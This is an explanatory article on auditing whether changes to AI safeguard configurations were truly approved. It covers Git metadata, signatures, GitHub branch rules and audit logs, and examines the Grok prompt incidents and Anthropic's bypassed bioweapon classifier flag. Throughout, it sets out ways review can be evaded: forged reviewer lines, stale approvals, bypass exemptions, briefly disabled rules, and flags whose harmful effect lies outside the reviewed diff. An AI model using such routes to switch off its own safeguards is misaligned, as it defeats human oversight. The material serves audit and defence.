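# Proving that a change to an AI safeguard was approved, not only who wrote it

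## What a change history records about authors, reviewers and deployment

An AI service consists of a model and the protections around it. How those protections behave depends on files and settings called the safeguard configuration. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before anything a user types), the thresholds of classifiers (programs that score text for signs of harm) and the flags that switch individual protections on or off. Companies keep these files under version control, usually with the program Git, which saves each version with a name, a date and a comment. Many companies also apply two-person control, which means that one employee writes a change and another has to approve it before it takes effect.

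After an incident or during an audit, someone has to check whether people followed that rule: did a named second person approve this exact change before it reached production, meaning the machines that serve real users? Often the surviving records prove only that somebody wrote the change. This is easy to miss because a tidy change history looks much the same whether it proves approval or only authorship.

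Suppose a safeguard configuration contains the line `block_threshold: 0.50`. A classifier scores every model output between 0 and 1, and the service blocks any output that scores at or above the threshold. Alice, an engineer, proposes raising the number to 0.80 so that the service blocks less, perhaps because customers have complained that it withholds harmless medical answers. She asks Bob to approve the change. Once it is live, an output with a score of 0.65, which the service used to block, reaches the user. The edit replaces a single character, and a routine test of whether the service starts and answers will still pass. A reviewer in a hurry could mistake the higher number for the stricter setting.

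### What Git stores for Alice's commit

When Alice saves her change, Git creates a commit, a snapshot of all the files in the repository with some data attached. The *Pro Git* book on Git's website builds one by hand, and the same steps apply to her file. Git first puts a short header in front of the file's contents (the type of object, the length in bytes and a null byte) and computes a hash of the whole, a 40-character fingerprint. If the file holds only the threshold line, the calculation is:

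ID = SHA-1( "blob 22" + null byte + "block_threshold: 0.80" + line end )

Swapping the 5 for an 8 leaves the length at 22 bytes and produces an entirely different fingerprint. Git then writes a list of file names with the fingerprint of each file's contents, and fingerprints that list too. The result for the top-level folder is the tree hash, and it depends on the files alone. Last comes the commit itself, a few lines of text:

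```
tree       (hash of all files, threshold at 0.80)
parent     (hash of the previous commit, threshold at 0.50)
author     Alice <alice@example.com>  (date and time)
committer  Alice <alice@example.com>  (date and time)

Raise block_threshold to 0.80
```

The data-model page of Git's manual lists a commit's required fields as the tree, parent or parents, author and author date, committer and commit date, and message. Git has no built-in field for an approval, a reviewer or a deployment.

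The commit's ID is a hash of all that text. Two commits with identical files share a tree hash, but even a corrected typo in the message gives them different commit IDs. Git computes the difference between a commit and its parent each time someone asks to see it, rather than storing a list of changed lines. When Bob reads "0.50 became 0.80" on his screen, he is seeing a comparison between two snapshots, which would be different if the commit had a different parent.

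Alice's name and the date are free text. Git's commit command has options to override the author and the author date, and it takes the committer's name and date from settings on the user's own computer. According to the manual, the name "has no effect on authentication". Alice could write a commit with Bob as its author and last Tuesday as its date, and Git would store it without an error.

False entries can also arise by accident. *Hardening fixes lead to hard questions* (Corbet, 2025) recounts how the Linux developer Kees Cook submitted four commits from a repository that turned out to contain altered copies of other people's work. Several named Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux and Git, as the committer of versions he had never made. The files matched his originals, but the metadata and commit IDs had changed. Torvalds suspected malice and had an administrator disable Cook's account.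 Cook then retraced his steps, partly from the reflog, Git's local log of where each branch has pointed. He had run a tool that adds review lines to existing commits, missed its warning that it was about to modify 39 of them, and uploaded the result. The administrator restored his account.

Writing about the same case on the kernel mailing list, Torvalds (2025) said that naming somebody else as author is normal, because that field is for credit, but that naming somebody else as committer is "lying". He thought the same of keeping the old committer date on a rewritten commit. This is a norm for people who build tools, and the tool's maintainer agreed to follow it, but Git does not enforce it.

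Alice can make a commit harder to fake by adding a cryptographic signature. She signs with a private key that only she should hold, and Git stores the signature inside the commit. The signature covers the rest of the commit's text, so changing the tree hash, names, dates or message afterwards makes it invalid. It doesn't prove that what Alice typed was true, and a backdated commit can still have a valid signature. The key also doesn't have to belong to the named author or committer. In an example in Git's manual, the author is "A U Thor", the committer is "C O Mitter" and the good signature is from "Eris Discordia", with a warning that nothing indicates the signature belongs to its supposed owner.

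Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues write in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, a 2025 conference paper, that signing lets an auditor identify without doubt who committed a piece of code. They add that Git has no way to distribute keys or manage which ones to trust. The identification is therefore only as reliable as the list, kept outside Git, that matches keys to employees. If that list is sound, an investigator can tie the 0.80 commit to Alice's key, but her signature doesn't show whether Bob approved the change. He could sign a tag, a named pointer to her commit with his own message, and write "approved" in it, but Git ignores the word and will merge her change with or without the tag. Enforcing such statements requires an additional scheme, such as gittuf, which these researchers built.

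### "Reviewed-by" lines

Many projects instead record reviewers in the commit message, with a closing line such as "Reviewed-by: Bob". Git calls these lines trailers and recognises them by their layout and their position at the end of the message. Whoever writes the commit can name anyone as a reviewer, without that person's involvement. For example, the Git manual shows a command that adds a "Reviewed-by" line for Bob to a patch exported from the latest commit, and no step requires Bob to do anything.

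The convention has a definite meaning when a community upholds it. *Submitting patches*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says that a reviewer who offers the line formally declares that they have carried out a technical review, that the submitter has answered their concerns satisfactorily, and that they know of no issue that should keep the patch out. The reviewer emails the line to a mailing list, and the patch's author copies it into the commit message. If a later version changes substantially, the author should remove the line and usually mention the removal in the notes below the patch's separator. Git drops those notes when a maintainer applies the patch, so the explanation never enters the permanent history. The person whose work is under review therefore both adds and removes the line. Others can check it against the reviewer's own email because the mailing list is public; without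 the list, they would have only the author's word.

Recording an approval in the commit message also creates a timing problem, because Git includes the message when it computes a commit's ID. If Alice adds Bob's name after he has read and approved her commit, she creates a new commit with a new ID, and the one Bob read does not carry his name. If she adds his name before he reads the commit, she records an approval he has not yet given. An honest team can accept the later addition, since the tree hash stays the same and anyone who still has both commits can confirm that the files match. But after the amendment no branch leads to the old commit, and Git may delete it once its reflog entry expires.

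Kernel developers disagree about whether the name after "Reviewed-by" must belong to a person. In May 2026 an automated reviewer issued such a line, one developer protested, and another asked where the rules forbade it. Corbet (2026), who wrote the kernel's definition, replied that he had meant human reviewers but that the text did not settle the matter. Ryabitsev (2026), who maintains the kernel's tool for collecting these lines, argued that an AI agent must not use such lines, because adding one's name to a commit means accepting a "binding responsibility" for the change.

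### From proposal to production

In most companies the approval happens elsewhere, on a code-hosting platform such as GitHub or GitLab, which stores the repository and runs a review process around it. Alice uploads her commit and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the main branch. Bob reads the comparison and presses a button. Someone, or the platform itself, merges. A deployment system then copies the new file to the production machines. Each step leaves something behind, in different hands:

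| Step | Record | Who keeps it | Comes with a copy of the repository? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice commits | The commit; an entry in her reflog | Alice's computer, until she uploads the commit | The commit does, the reflog does not |
| She opens a pull request | The proposal, its discussion and the log of her uploads | The platform | No, apart from the commits |
| Bob approves | An approval record with his account and the time | The platform | No |
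| The change merges | The main branch's new position; a log entry | Git holds the position, the platform the log | The position does, the log does not |
| The change goes live | A release log with version, machines and time | The company's deployment system | No |

Git does not reliably record when a change joined the main branch, and it does not record deployment at all. A branch is only a name that points to a commit. When the main branch moves forward to include Alice's change, Git records the time in a reflog, which is not copied with the repository. Someone who copies the repository a month later therefore gets the 0.80 commit with no reliable sign of when it joined the main branch. A merge can create its own dated commit, but that date too is whatever the merging software wrote. Deployment may happen a week after the merge, or before it if an engineer copies a file to the servers by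 hand.

Git also has no rules about who may write to which part of a repository, as Yelgundhalli and colleagues point out, so companies leave access control to the platform. The requirement that Bob approve is a platform setting, part of what GitHub calls branch protection. The platform stores this setting and the activity log outside the repository. Relying on either means trusting the platform and its administrators.

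### Five questions for any approval record

An investigator must answer five questions to establish that Bob approved Alice's change in the sense that two-person control requires. A change history can look complete and still leave any of them unanswered.

1. Who approved? The commit message ends with "Reviewed-by: Bob", and Bob works on the classifier team, so the line looks right. Alice typed it. An approval record on the platform is better evidence, because someone had to log in as Bob to create it, though it still identifies an account. If Alice also controls a second account, the record has two names in it and the change had one person behind it.

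2. What exactly was approved? Bob approved a version that raised the threshold to 0.60. Alice then amended the commit to 0.80 and kept his line. His approval is genuine, the final commit is genuine, and he never saw the number that went live. To rule this out, the approval has to name a commit ID or a tree hash, and someone has to compare it with what merged.

3. Did approval come before production? Alice's commit carries a time of 13:50 and Bob's approval a time of 14:40, a plausible order. But she copied the file to the servers at 14:05, and for 35 minutes the service ran on her decision alone. Only the deployment system's log contains the 14:05. An investigator who has just the repository and the pull request will see a change that went through review in the normal way.

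4. Which rule was in force? The settings page shows that every change to the main branch needs one approval. It shows today's settings. Yelgundhalli and colleagues describe how a single privileged user, or an attacker with that user's password, can disable a rule briefly, make a change that would have violated it, and switch the rule back on. Afterwards the page looks as it did before. The investigator needs the settings as they stood at the minute of the merge, which means a log of changes to the settings themselves.

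5. Who could have altered the record? Because each commit contains its parent's ID, a person who rewrites an old commit changes the ID of every commit after it. Anyone who kept a copy, or merely wrote down a recent ID, will notice. Someone who receives the repository for the first time after the rewriting gets a history that is consistent from end to end. The platform's log lacks even this protection: Yelgundhalli and colleagues note that a compromised platform can drop, reorder or change its entries, and that on a platform which a company hosts itself the company's own administrators are a concern.

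The fifth question affects how far the answers to the other four can be trusted, because a record is weaker evidence if people with a reason to change it were able to. If the person who merged the 0.80 threshold also administers the platform, a clean approval record for that change deserves less trust than it would if nobody on the team could edit it.

### Who can reach which records

How many of the five questions a person can answer depends on what evidence they can get. An internal investigator can get the most. She can compare the times in the approval record, the log of settings changes and the deployment log, and check the reflog from Alice's laptop if it has not expired. She can also ask Bob what he remembers. But her evidence may not be independent, because the administrators who export the logs for her may be involved themselves or be colleagues of the people who are.

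An external auditor works from what the company provides, such as an export of pull requests or a screenshot of the settings page. Direct access would be better evidence, but according to Yelgundhalli and colleagues, seeing the rules unambiguously on current platforms requires the same privileges as changing them, and a company has good reason not to give those to an outsider. The auditor can recompute every hash in a copy of the repository without trusting anyone. Checking that the export of approvals is complete is much harder, because the company produced the list and a missing entry leaves no gap in it.

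A public reader has at most a published repository, and for many safeguard configurations only the company's own account of events. If the company publishes the file, a reader can confirm that the threshold in the latest commit is 0.80 and, given a trustworthy list of keys, that Alice's key signed the commit. The reader can't confirm whether the production machines use that file or whether Bob ever looked at it. Readers of the Linux kernel's history can find a reviewer's original email and compare it with the line in the commit that records the review. A company would have trouble offering the same check for a classifier threshold, which it may prefer to keep from people who are trying to get past the classifier.

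## Two AI incidents: Grok's unreviewed prompt and Anthropic's classifier flag

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice had to explain a change to its Grok chatbot's system prompt that had gone live without proper approval. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that a flag had kept its biological-weapons classifiers from running on part of its traffic for eleven months. Outsiders know of these events mainly from what the companies and their staff wrote afterwards. They can compare these accounts with each other but can't check them against the companies' records.

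### February 2025: a change nobody confirmed

In February 2025, a post that spread on X, the social network that Musk also owns, showed that Grok 3's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). The change was already live when users reported it, and xAI then reversed it (The Decoder, 2025).

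VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. Babuschkin's answers leave this unclear. In one post, he wished the employee had talked to him or asked for confirmation first. But eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed the change, which suggests that xAI did have reviewers for prompts.

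Both statements could be true. A colleague may have approved the change without noticing what it did, and by "confirmation" Babuschkin may have meant checking with someone senior. In that case, xAI had two-person control, but the reviewer approved a bad change. Alternatively, reviewers may have looked at prompt changes only after they went live, in which case one employee could deploy a new prompt alone. A timestamped approval record would distinguish between these possibilities, but xAI did not publish one.

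Babuschkin's post about the missing confirmation is no longer on X. The programmer Simon Willison, who later quoted it from a screenshot, calls it a "now deleted tweet". Its wording survives because a journalist and at least one user copied it. The main public evidence about who approved this change was a message that its author could delete.

### May 2025: a review process that "was circumvented"

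Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how, in the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began answering X users with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when their questions were unrelated. The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 AM PST. Its statement, which VentureBeat quotes at length, contained one sentence about approval: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident."

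The stated time, "3:15 AM PST", is also ambiguous. California is on daylight time in May, so the time is 11:15 UTC if taken literally, but 10:15 UTC if the writer meant local time. Anyone matching it against a deployment log would have to check both.

In its sentence about review, xAI did not identify who circumvented the process. It did not name the author of the change, and Engadget noted that it did not reveal what had happened to the staff involved. xAI also did not explain how the review was circumvented, and it published no approval record and no log entry showing a bypass.

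Several quite different events would fit the word "circumvented":

- An engineer with access to the production machines edited the live prompt directly. The repository would then contain no commit for the change.
- An administrator merged the change with an override. The platform's log should show the override and the administrator's account.
- Someone switched off the review requirement for a few minutes. Only a log of changes to the settings would reveal it.
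- The author approved the change from a second account. The approval record would look normal.

xAI promised "additional checks and measures" to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, a pledge that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also quotes. Whether such checks would have prevented the May change depends on the route. A stricter approval rule on the repository can stop an administrator's override, but it does nothing about a direct edit on the servers. Since xAI didn't disclose the route, outsiders can't tell whether it closed it.

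The company also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where, it said, the public could review every change and give feedback. This lets readers compare the official text with how Grok behaves. But they can't block a change, so their comments can't serve as the second person's approval. If somebody edits the live prompt directly, the published copy doesn't change.

### A flag meant for internal use

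Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. Its section 4, on chemical and biological weapons, discloses the flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts the disclosure in detail. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by the blogger thezvi, gives the same main figures and places the passage in subsection 4.5.8.2.2.

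The gap was in Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to a model and rate its answers. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from these platforms, because that traffic carried a flag intended only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and logging. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

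Anthropic had planned several separate protections. Its report on the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, which include these classifiers, lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls under separate headings, and describes manual vetting for users exempted from the classifiers. On the feedback platforms, however, one flag disabled the blocking and also cut off the records that later monitoring would have needed. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors could not have screened out people seeking such weapons. A footnote adds that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example in red-teaming, which tests a model by trying to provoke harmful answers.

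Neither The Next Web nor thezvi identifies who set the flag, mentions anyone approving it, or explains how Anthropic found the gap. Both were summarizing a 186-page document, so these omissions are weak evidence about what Anthropic wrote and even weaker evidence about what it knows.

In a second incident on the same platforms, in April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic that contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using models directly. The company closed that route the same day. The Next Web presents this as a separate failure and doesn't connect the tip with the discovery of the flag, so the incident doesn't supply the missing explanation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review, is of little help either because it assessed a different section of the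 document.

### What the transcript review could find

Although the flag had stopped the usual logging, the raw transcripts still existed. Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming.

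Employees then read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found no clear misuse, but a few conversations contained information with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic judges it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The finding is stronger for ordinary contractors than for red-teamers. Anthropic says an attacker could have entered through a red-teaming job, where dangerous questions would have looked like part of the work, but staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The finding also depends on how reliably Claude Sonnet 5 flagged dangerous messages among 133 million exchanges, and The Next Web gives no error rate.

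None of this shows whether anyone approved the flag. The transcripts can show what people did while the classifiers were off, but the decision that left them off would be recorded elsewhere.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. It now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. If the people who assessed the company's risks did not have these platforms in mind, an engineer who reviewed the flag a year earlier may well not have either. This is indirect evidence of what a reviewer would have noticed, and it doesn't establish that anyone reviewed the flag.

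Anthropic concluded that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Another failure in the same report supports that worry. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several model generations without anyone noticing. In both cases, people had reason to believe an existing protection was working.

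### The five questions applied

For the May 2025 prompt change and for Anthropic's flag, the public accounts support these answers:

| Question | Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Anthropic's flag |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | xAI named neither an author nor a reviewer | The accounts name neither |
| What exactly was approved? | Apparently nothing; xAI described the instruction only as directing "a specific response on a political topic" | Perhaps the flag itself; no sign that anyone approved running contractor traffic without classifiers |
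| Did approval come before production? | The change was live from about 3:15 AM; xAI mentioned no approval, early or late | The gap dates from the first deployment in May 2025; no approval date |
| Which rule was in force? | A code review process for prompt changes; unclear whether software enforced it | Manual vetting for exempted users; unclear whether any rule covered this flag |
| Who could have altered the record? | Unknown; a person able to bypass review may also have been able to edit logs | Unknown for approvals; for the traffic, the flag prevented the usual record from being made |

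The row on rules is the least certain for xAI. In May the company referred to its "existing" review process but didn't disclose when it began. The process may have been in place in February, when reviewers reportedly missed a change, or xAI may have introduced or tightened it afterwards. An investigator who found the rule written down in May would still need to know whether the software blocked unapproved changes or employees were simply expected to ask for approval.

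### Missing approval and uninformed approval

By xAI's account, the May change reached production without a second person approving it. In Anthropic's case, a second person may have approved the flag without knowing what it would do. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether that happened. If one engineer set the flag alone, that change also lacked approval.

Alice's classifier shows how uninformed approval can come about. Suppose she leaves the threshold at 0.50 and edits the settings for a feedback platform instead:

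```
feedback_platform:
    internal_use: true
```

Bob sees one added line. He knows that the company's researchers use the platform, so the line looks accurate, and he approves it. The program that handles each output is in another file, which Alice has not touched:

```
if not internal_use:
    save_to_log(output)
    if score(output) >= block_threshold:
        block(output)
```

With the flag on, the program skips everything below the first line. Outputs with scores of 0.65 and 0.99 both get through, although even the raised threshold of 0.80 would have blocked the second. Anyone who checks the threshold afterwards will find it at the correct value of 0.50.

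Bob's mistake is easy to make. In Anthropic's case, too, employees shared the infrastructure with outside contractors, so a label like "internal use" would have been correct for some of the traffic. A reviewer thinking only of the employees would have had no reason to object.

The two files could also have changed in the opposite order. Suppose the platform has had the flag for years, and it only kept test traffic out of the usage statistics. Later, another engineer adds the classifier and exempts internal use so that researchers can study harmful outputs. Her reviewer knows what the exemption does but doesn't know that it covers 50,000 contractors. Each change has an informed author and an attentive reviewer, but nobody has approved the combination.

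It is not known whether Anthropic's gap arose this way, but the dates would fit. The classifiers had never run on the feedback platforms, even when the first models with them went live, so an investigator who searches the history for a change that switched them off may find that none exists.

The two failures also leave different traces. When approval is missing, there is usually a mismatch in the records. Production may run text that no approved commit contains, or a merge may have no approval before it. An uninformed approval can leave a flawless record. Bob is a real second person, he approved the exact commit that merged, he did so before deployment, the rule was on, and nobody altered the logs. All five questions get good answers even though the classifier is off. The second question needs particular care because a commit ID identifies the text Bob approved, but not whether he understood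 its effect.

If Alice wants the classifier off, she doesn't need to get around the review. She can look for a setting whose harmful effect lies outside the lines Bob will see, and then ask him to approve it. A rule that stops her only when the damage is visible in the comparison therefore gives much less protection than it appears to. One could object that this is a failure of testing and has little to do with approval, since Bob's approval did mean that Alice wasn't acting alone, which is all two-person control requires. The objection has some force, because no company can expect a reviewer to trace every consequence of every line, but it assumes that Alice is honest.

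### What an internal investigator would need

At xAI, an investigator could begin with the prompt running in production just after 3:15 and search the repository for it. If no commit contains that text, somebody changed the prompt outside the repository, and she needs the servers' access logs and a list of who held the credentials. If a commit does contain it, she needs the time of the merge, the approval record, any override, and the log of settings changes for that night. For the February change, she would also need to know when a reviewer first opened it, which would show whether reviewers looked at it before it went live and missed the problem, or looked only afterwards.

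The Anthropic case requires a longer search because the decision may consist of several changes made months apart. The investigator needs the flag's history, including every program that read it and what each one did when the flag was on, and a dated list of the traffic that carried the flag. She can then work out when contractor traffic was first exempted from the classifiers and look for approvals of the changes that together caused the exemption.

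For each of those approvals, she would want to know what description of the change, which lines and what test results, if any, the reviewer saw. Test results would be especially useful. If someone had used the feedback platform to send a prompt that the classifier was known to block, the answer would have come back unblocked, and a reviewer who saw that result could not have missed the effect. Without such evidence, she has to ask the reviewers what they thought the flag meant. thezvi reports that an AI model now reviews Anthropic's pull requests. Where a model did the reviewing, she would depend on whatever comments the company kept.

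She should also find out why nobody noticed for eleven months. The flag stopped the logging too, so a chart built from the logs would have shown no unblocked harmful outputs from the feedback platforms, just as it would if the classifiers had been working perfectly. To see the gap, someone had to compare the number of exchanges the platforms handled with the number of outputs the classifiers scored, and those numbers came from different systems. The message or ticket from April 2026 in which an employee first reported the problem would show whether anyone made that comparison or the problem was found by luck.

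## GitHub's review rules and the records they leave

GitHub, the most widely used code-hosting platform, documents its review rules and logs in detail, so a reader can work out in advance what an investigator would find. A company can set the rules through branch protection or through rulesets, a newer feature that does much the same and can also cover every repository in an organisation (the shared account that holds a company's repositories).

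### How a required approval works

Suppose the company protects its main branch and requires one approval. Alice can no longer push to that branch directly. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a change gets in only through a pull request that enough reviewers with write permission have approved. So Alice pushes her commit to a separate branch and opens a pull request, which she can't approve herself. Bob reads the comparison and chooses "Approve", and GitHub saves the diff (the set of changed lines) as it stands at that moment. Anyone with write permission, including Alice, can then merge the pull request.

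Bob needs only write permission for his approval to count. He could be a web designer who has never heard of the classifier. To prevent that, the company can name code owners, people responsible for particular files, and require an approval from one of them. If the threshold file has several owners, any one will do, as GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* points out. Rulesets also let a company assign up to 15 teams to particular files and demand up to ten approvals from each. A team can have a requirement of zero, in which case GitHub adds it to the pull request for information and the merge doesn't wait for it. GitHub reads the file patterns in order, and a pattern that starts with an exclamation mark cancels earlier matches:

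```
safeguards/**
!safeguards/experiments/**
```

These two lines require the safety team to approve changes to `safeguards/classifier.yaml` but not changes to anything under `safeguards/experiments`. If production reads a setting from that folder, the setting can change without anyone on the safety team seeing it.

A ruleset can also require a pull request without requiring any approval. A manager could therefore truthfully tell an auditor that every change goes through a pull request, even if Alice merges her own changes without anyone else's approval.

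Bob can also choose "Request changes", which blocks the merge until he approves. But if he is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss his review, unless the company has limited who can dismiss reviews. Without that limit, Alice could dismiss Bob's objection and ask a colleague who knows less about the classifier to approve the change.

### When an approval goes stale

Alice can keep pushing commits after Bob has approved. Two optional settings deal with this, and they work differently.

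The first rule dismisses stale approvals. GitHub compares the current diff with the one it saved when Bob approved, and if they differ, his approval no longer counts. The diff can change because Alice pushes a new commit or because someone else's merge alters what her pull request would change. GitHub also checks the merge base, the latest commit that Alice's branch and the main branch have in common. If a new merge base brings in changes that Bob hasn't seen, he has to approve again. Otherwise, his approval usually stands, according to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

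The second setting requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. This closes a loophole in the rule against approving one's own work. Suppose Bob opens a pull request that corrects a comment. Alice pushes a commit to his branch that raises the threshold to 0.80, then approves the pull request. Her approval counts because she isn't the pull request's author, even though she wrote the new threshold and nobody else has approved it. With the setting on, GitHub would block the merge until somebody else approved.

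This setting leaves older approvals in place. If the rule requires two approvals, Bob and a colleague can both approve 0.60, Alice can push 0.80, and a new approval from Bob alone then satisfies the rule. The pull request shows two approvals, but the colleague approved only 0.60, which never went live. GitHub calls the setting a compromise for pull requests that need many reviews, and recommends that companies dismiss stale approvals if they worry about someone adding unapproved content to an approved pull request.

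The rule also checks only who made the latest push. If Bob corrects another typo after Alice's commit, he becomes the last pusher, and Alice can again satisfy the rule by approving her own threshold. GitHub's audit log has an event for another setting, which ignores approvals from anyone who contributed to the pull request. With that setting on, Alice's approval would not count.

### Who may bypass the rules

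By default, branch protection doesn't apply to the repository's administrators or to people with a special role that lets them bypass it. To include them, the company has to tick "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". Until it does, every administrator can merge without approval, even though the settings page shows that the main branch requires one.

A ruleset has a bypass list instead, which can contain roles, teams and automated apps. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) announced a second kind of entry, an exemption, for which GitHub "silently skips enforcement". An ordinary bypass requires the person to choose explicitly to break the rule, and it leaves prominent signs in the audit records. GitHub intends exemptions for trusted automation, such as a program that moves thousands of files between repositories. But if an exempt program also writes safeguard configuration, anyone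 who can control what it writes can get past review, probably without leaving a bypass entry.

A ruleset can also run in "Evaluate" mode, in which GitHub records what the rules would have blocked but blocks nothing. When a change breaks a rule in this mode, the log shows its result as "pass" and shows "fail" in a separate evaluation field. An investigator who reads only the result field will think the change complied.

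Anyone who can read a repository can look up its active rulesets. This partly answers the complaint by Yelgundhalli and colleagues that nobody can see a platform's rules unambiguously without the power to change them, but the exceptions are harder to see. According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*, GitHub leaves out the bypass list when an administrator downloads a ruleset as a file. An auditor who receives that file can read the rule's requirements but can't tell from it who is allowed to bypass them.

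### What each event leaves behind

GitHub keeps these records in several places. Each review is an entry attached to the pull request, and GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* lists its fields. The pull request's timeline shows merges and dismissals, which *Issue event types* describes for the edition of GitHub that companies host themselves. Each check of a push against the rules produces a rule suite, described in *REST API endpoints for rule suites*. The audit log covers the whole organisation, and *Audit log events for your organization* lists its fields.

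| Event | Record | Contents | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob approves | Review entry | Account, verdict, time, comment, commit ID | Anyone who can read the pull request | As long as the pull request |
| His approval goes stale | Dismissal event in the timeline | Time, earlier verdict, the commit that caused it | Anyone who can read the pull request | As long as the pull request |
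| The change merges | Merge event in the timeline | Account, time, commit ID | Anyone who can read the pull request | As long as the pull request |
| Any of the three above | Audit-log entry | Account, time, pull request; no commit ID | Organisation owners | 180 days |
| Someone bypasses a rule | Rule suite | Account, branch, commit IDs before and after, time, result for each rule | People who may read the repository's administration settings | No period stated; the search filter reaches back a month at most |
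| An administrator overrides branch protection | Audit-log entry | Account, time, commit IDs before and after, reasons | Organisation owners | 180 days |
| An administrator edits a ruleset | Audit-log entry | Account, time, old and new status, changes to rules and bypass list | Organisation owners | 180 days |
| Someone pushes with Git | Git event in the audit log | Account, time, repository | Organisation owners | Seven days |

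GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* and *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise* both give the 180-day figure, the second for companies with several organisations. But the first page also mentions "up to seven months" for events other than Git events, and 90 to 120 days for one of the two programming interfaces to the log. An investigator should plan on 180 days at most and export early. She should also set a start date when she searches, because the log shows only the past three months by default and an older entry can look as if it never existed.

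The export leaves out Git events for anything people do in the browser, and GitHub gives merging a pull request as an example. If Alice merged a change with the button, the export has no Git event showing when it joined the main branch, even on the first day.

The audit log's entry for a submitted review has no field for the verdict, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer approved the change, objected to it or only commented. To find out, an investigator has to take the review's number from the log and look up the review on the pull request.

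The review entry may not show which commit Bob read or what he originally wrote. Its commit ID is supposed to be the latest commit in the pull request at the time of the review. A program that submits a review for Bob can name a commit; otherwise, GitHub fills in the most recent one. If the program names no commit and Alice pushes 0.80 while Bob is still reading 0.60, GitHub could attach his approval to a commit he never opened. Bob can also edit his comment months later, changing "fine for the internal test" to "fine for production". The audit log's list of review events includes submitting, dismissing and deleting a review, but not editing its text.

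### Merge, squash and rebase

When somebody merges Alice's pull request on GitHub, the commit that ends up on the main branch may not be the one Bob approved, depending on which of three merge methods the company uses.

With an ordinary merge, GitHub adds Alice's commits unchanged and creates a merge commit that joins them to the main branch. Her commits keep their IDs and her signature. GitHub signs the merge commit with its own key, as it does other commits that people make through its website.

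In a squash merge, GitHub combines all of Alice's commits into one commit with a new ID and GitHub's signature. Neither the commit Bob approved nor Alice's signature appears in the main branch's history.

With a rebase, GitHub copies each of Alice's commits onto the top of the main branch. The copies have new IDs and no signatures. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that GitHub won't sign the copies as itself because it didn't create the content, and can't sign them as Alice because it doesn't have her private key.

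After a squash or a rebase, then, the ID in Bob's review matches nothing on the main branch, even if everyone behaved perfectly. The investigator has to compare contents. Call the commit Bob approved P, the point on the main branch it started from B0, the main branch just before the merge B1, and the last commit that the merge produced M. If nobody else merged anything in the meantime, B0 and B1 are the same and the check is simple:

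tree(M) = tree(P)

If the main branch did move, the tree hashes normally differ, because M also contains other people's work. She then compares the change Bob saw with the change that went in:

diff(B0, P) = diff(B1, M)

For Alice's one-line edit, both sides should be "0.50 became 0.80". A company can make this easier by requiring branches to be up to date before they merge, which is GitHub's default when the company requires automated tests. If Bob approves after the last update, the simple check works.

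GitHub runs a related check itself. When a company has set GitHub to dismiss stale approvals or to require approval of the latest push, a person can build the merge commit on their own computer and push it to the protected branch, but GitHub rejects the commit unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub would have produced. This ties the merged files to the pull request as long as GitHub computes the merge correctly, which its merge queue failed to do in April 2026.

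### What "Verified" means

GitHub puts a green "Verified" label next to a commit when it has checked the signature against a key it trusts for that signer. The label means that the holder of the key signed the commit. It doesn't show that anyone reviewed the change, although people read it as a seal of quality and an auditor could easily mistake it for evidence of review. When someone merges or squashes on the website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key, so the label confirms only that somebody used the website.

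GitHub's "Verified" label doesn't show whether anyone approved a change. If an administrator merges Alice's change to 0.80 in the browser without approval, the merge commit still gets the label, whereas if the company merges by rebase, the commit on the main branch doesn't get it, even if Bob reviewed the change carefully.

When GitHub first verifies a signature and labels the commit, it also stores a timestamped record that GitHub says nobody can edit. Alice can type any date into her commit, but this record shows that the commit had reached GitHub by the recorded time, so the investigator can use it to catch a backdated commit. GitHub doesn't check old commits again, so the label stays even if Alice's key later turns out to have been stolen and she revokes it.

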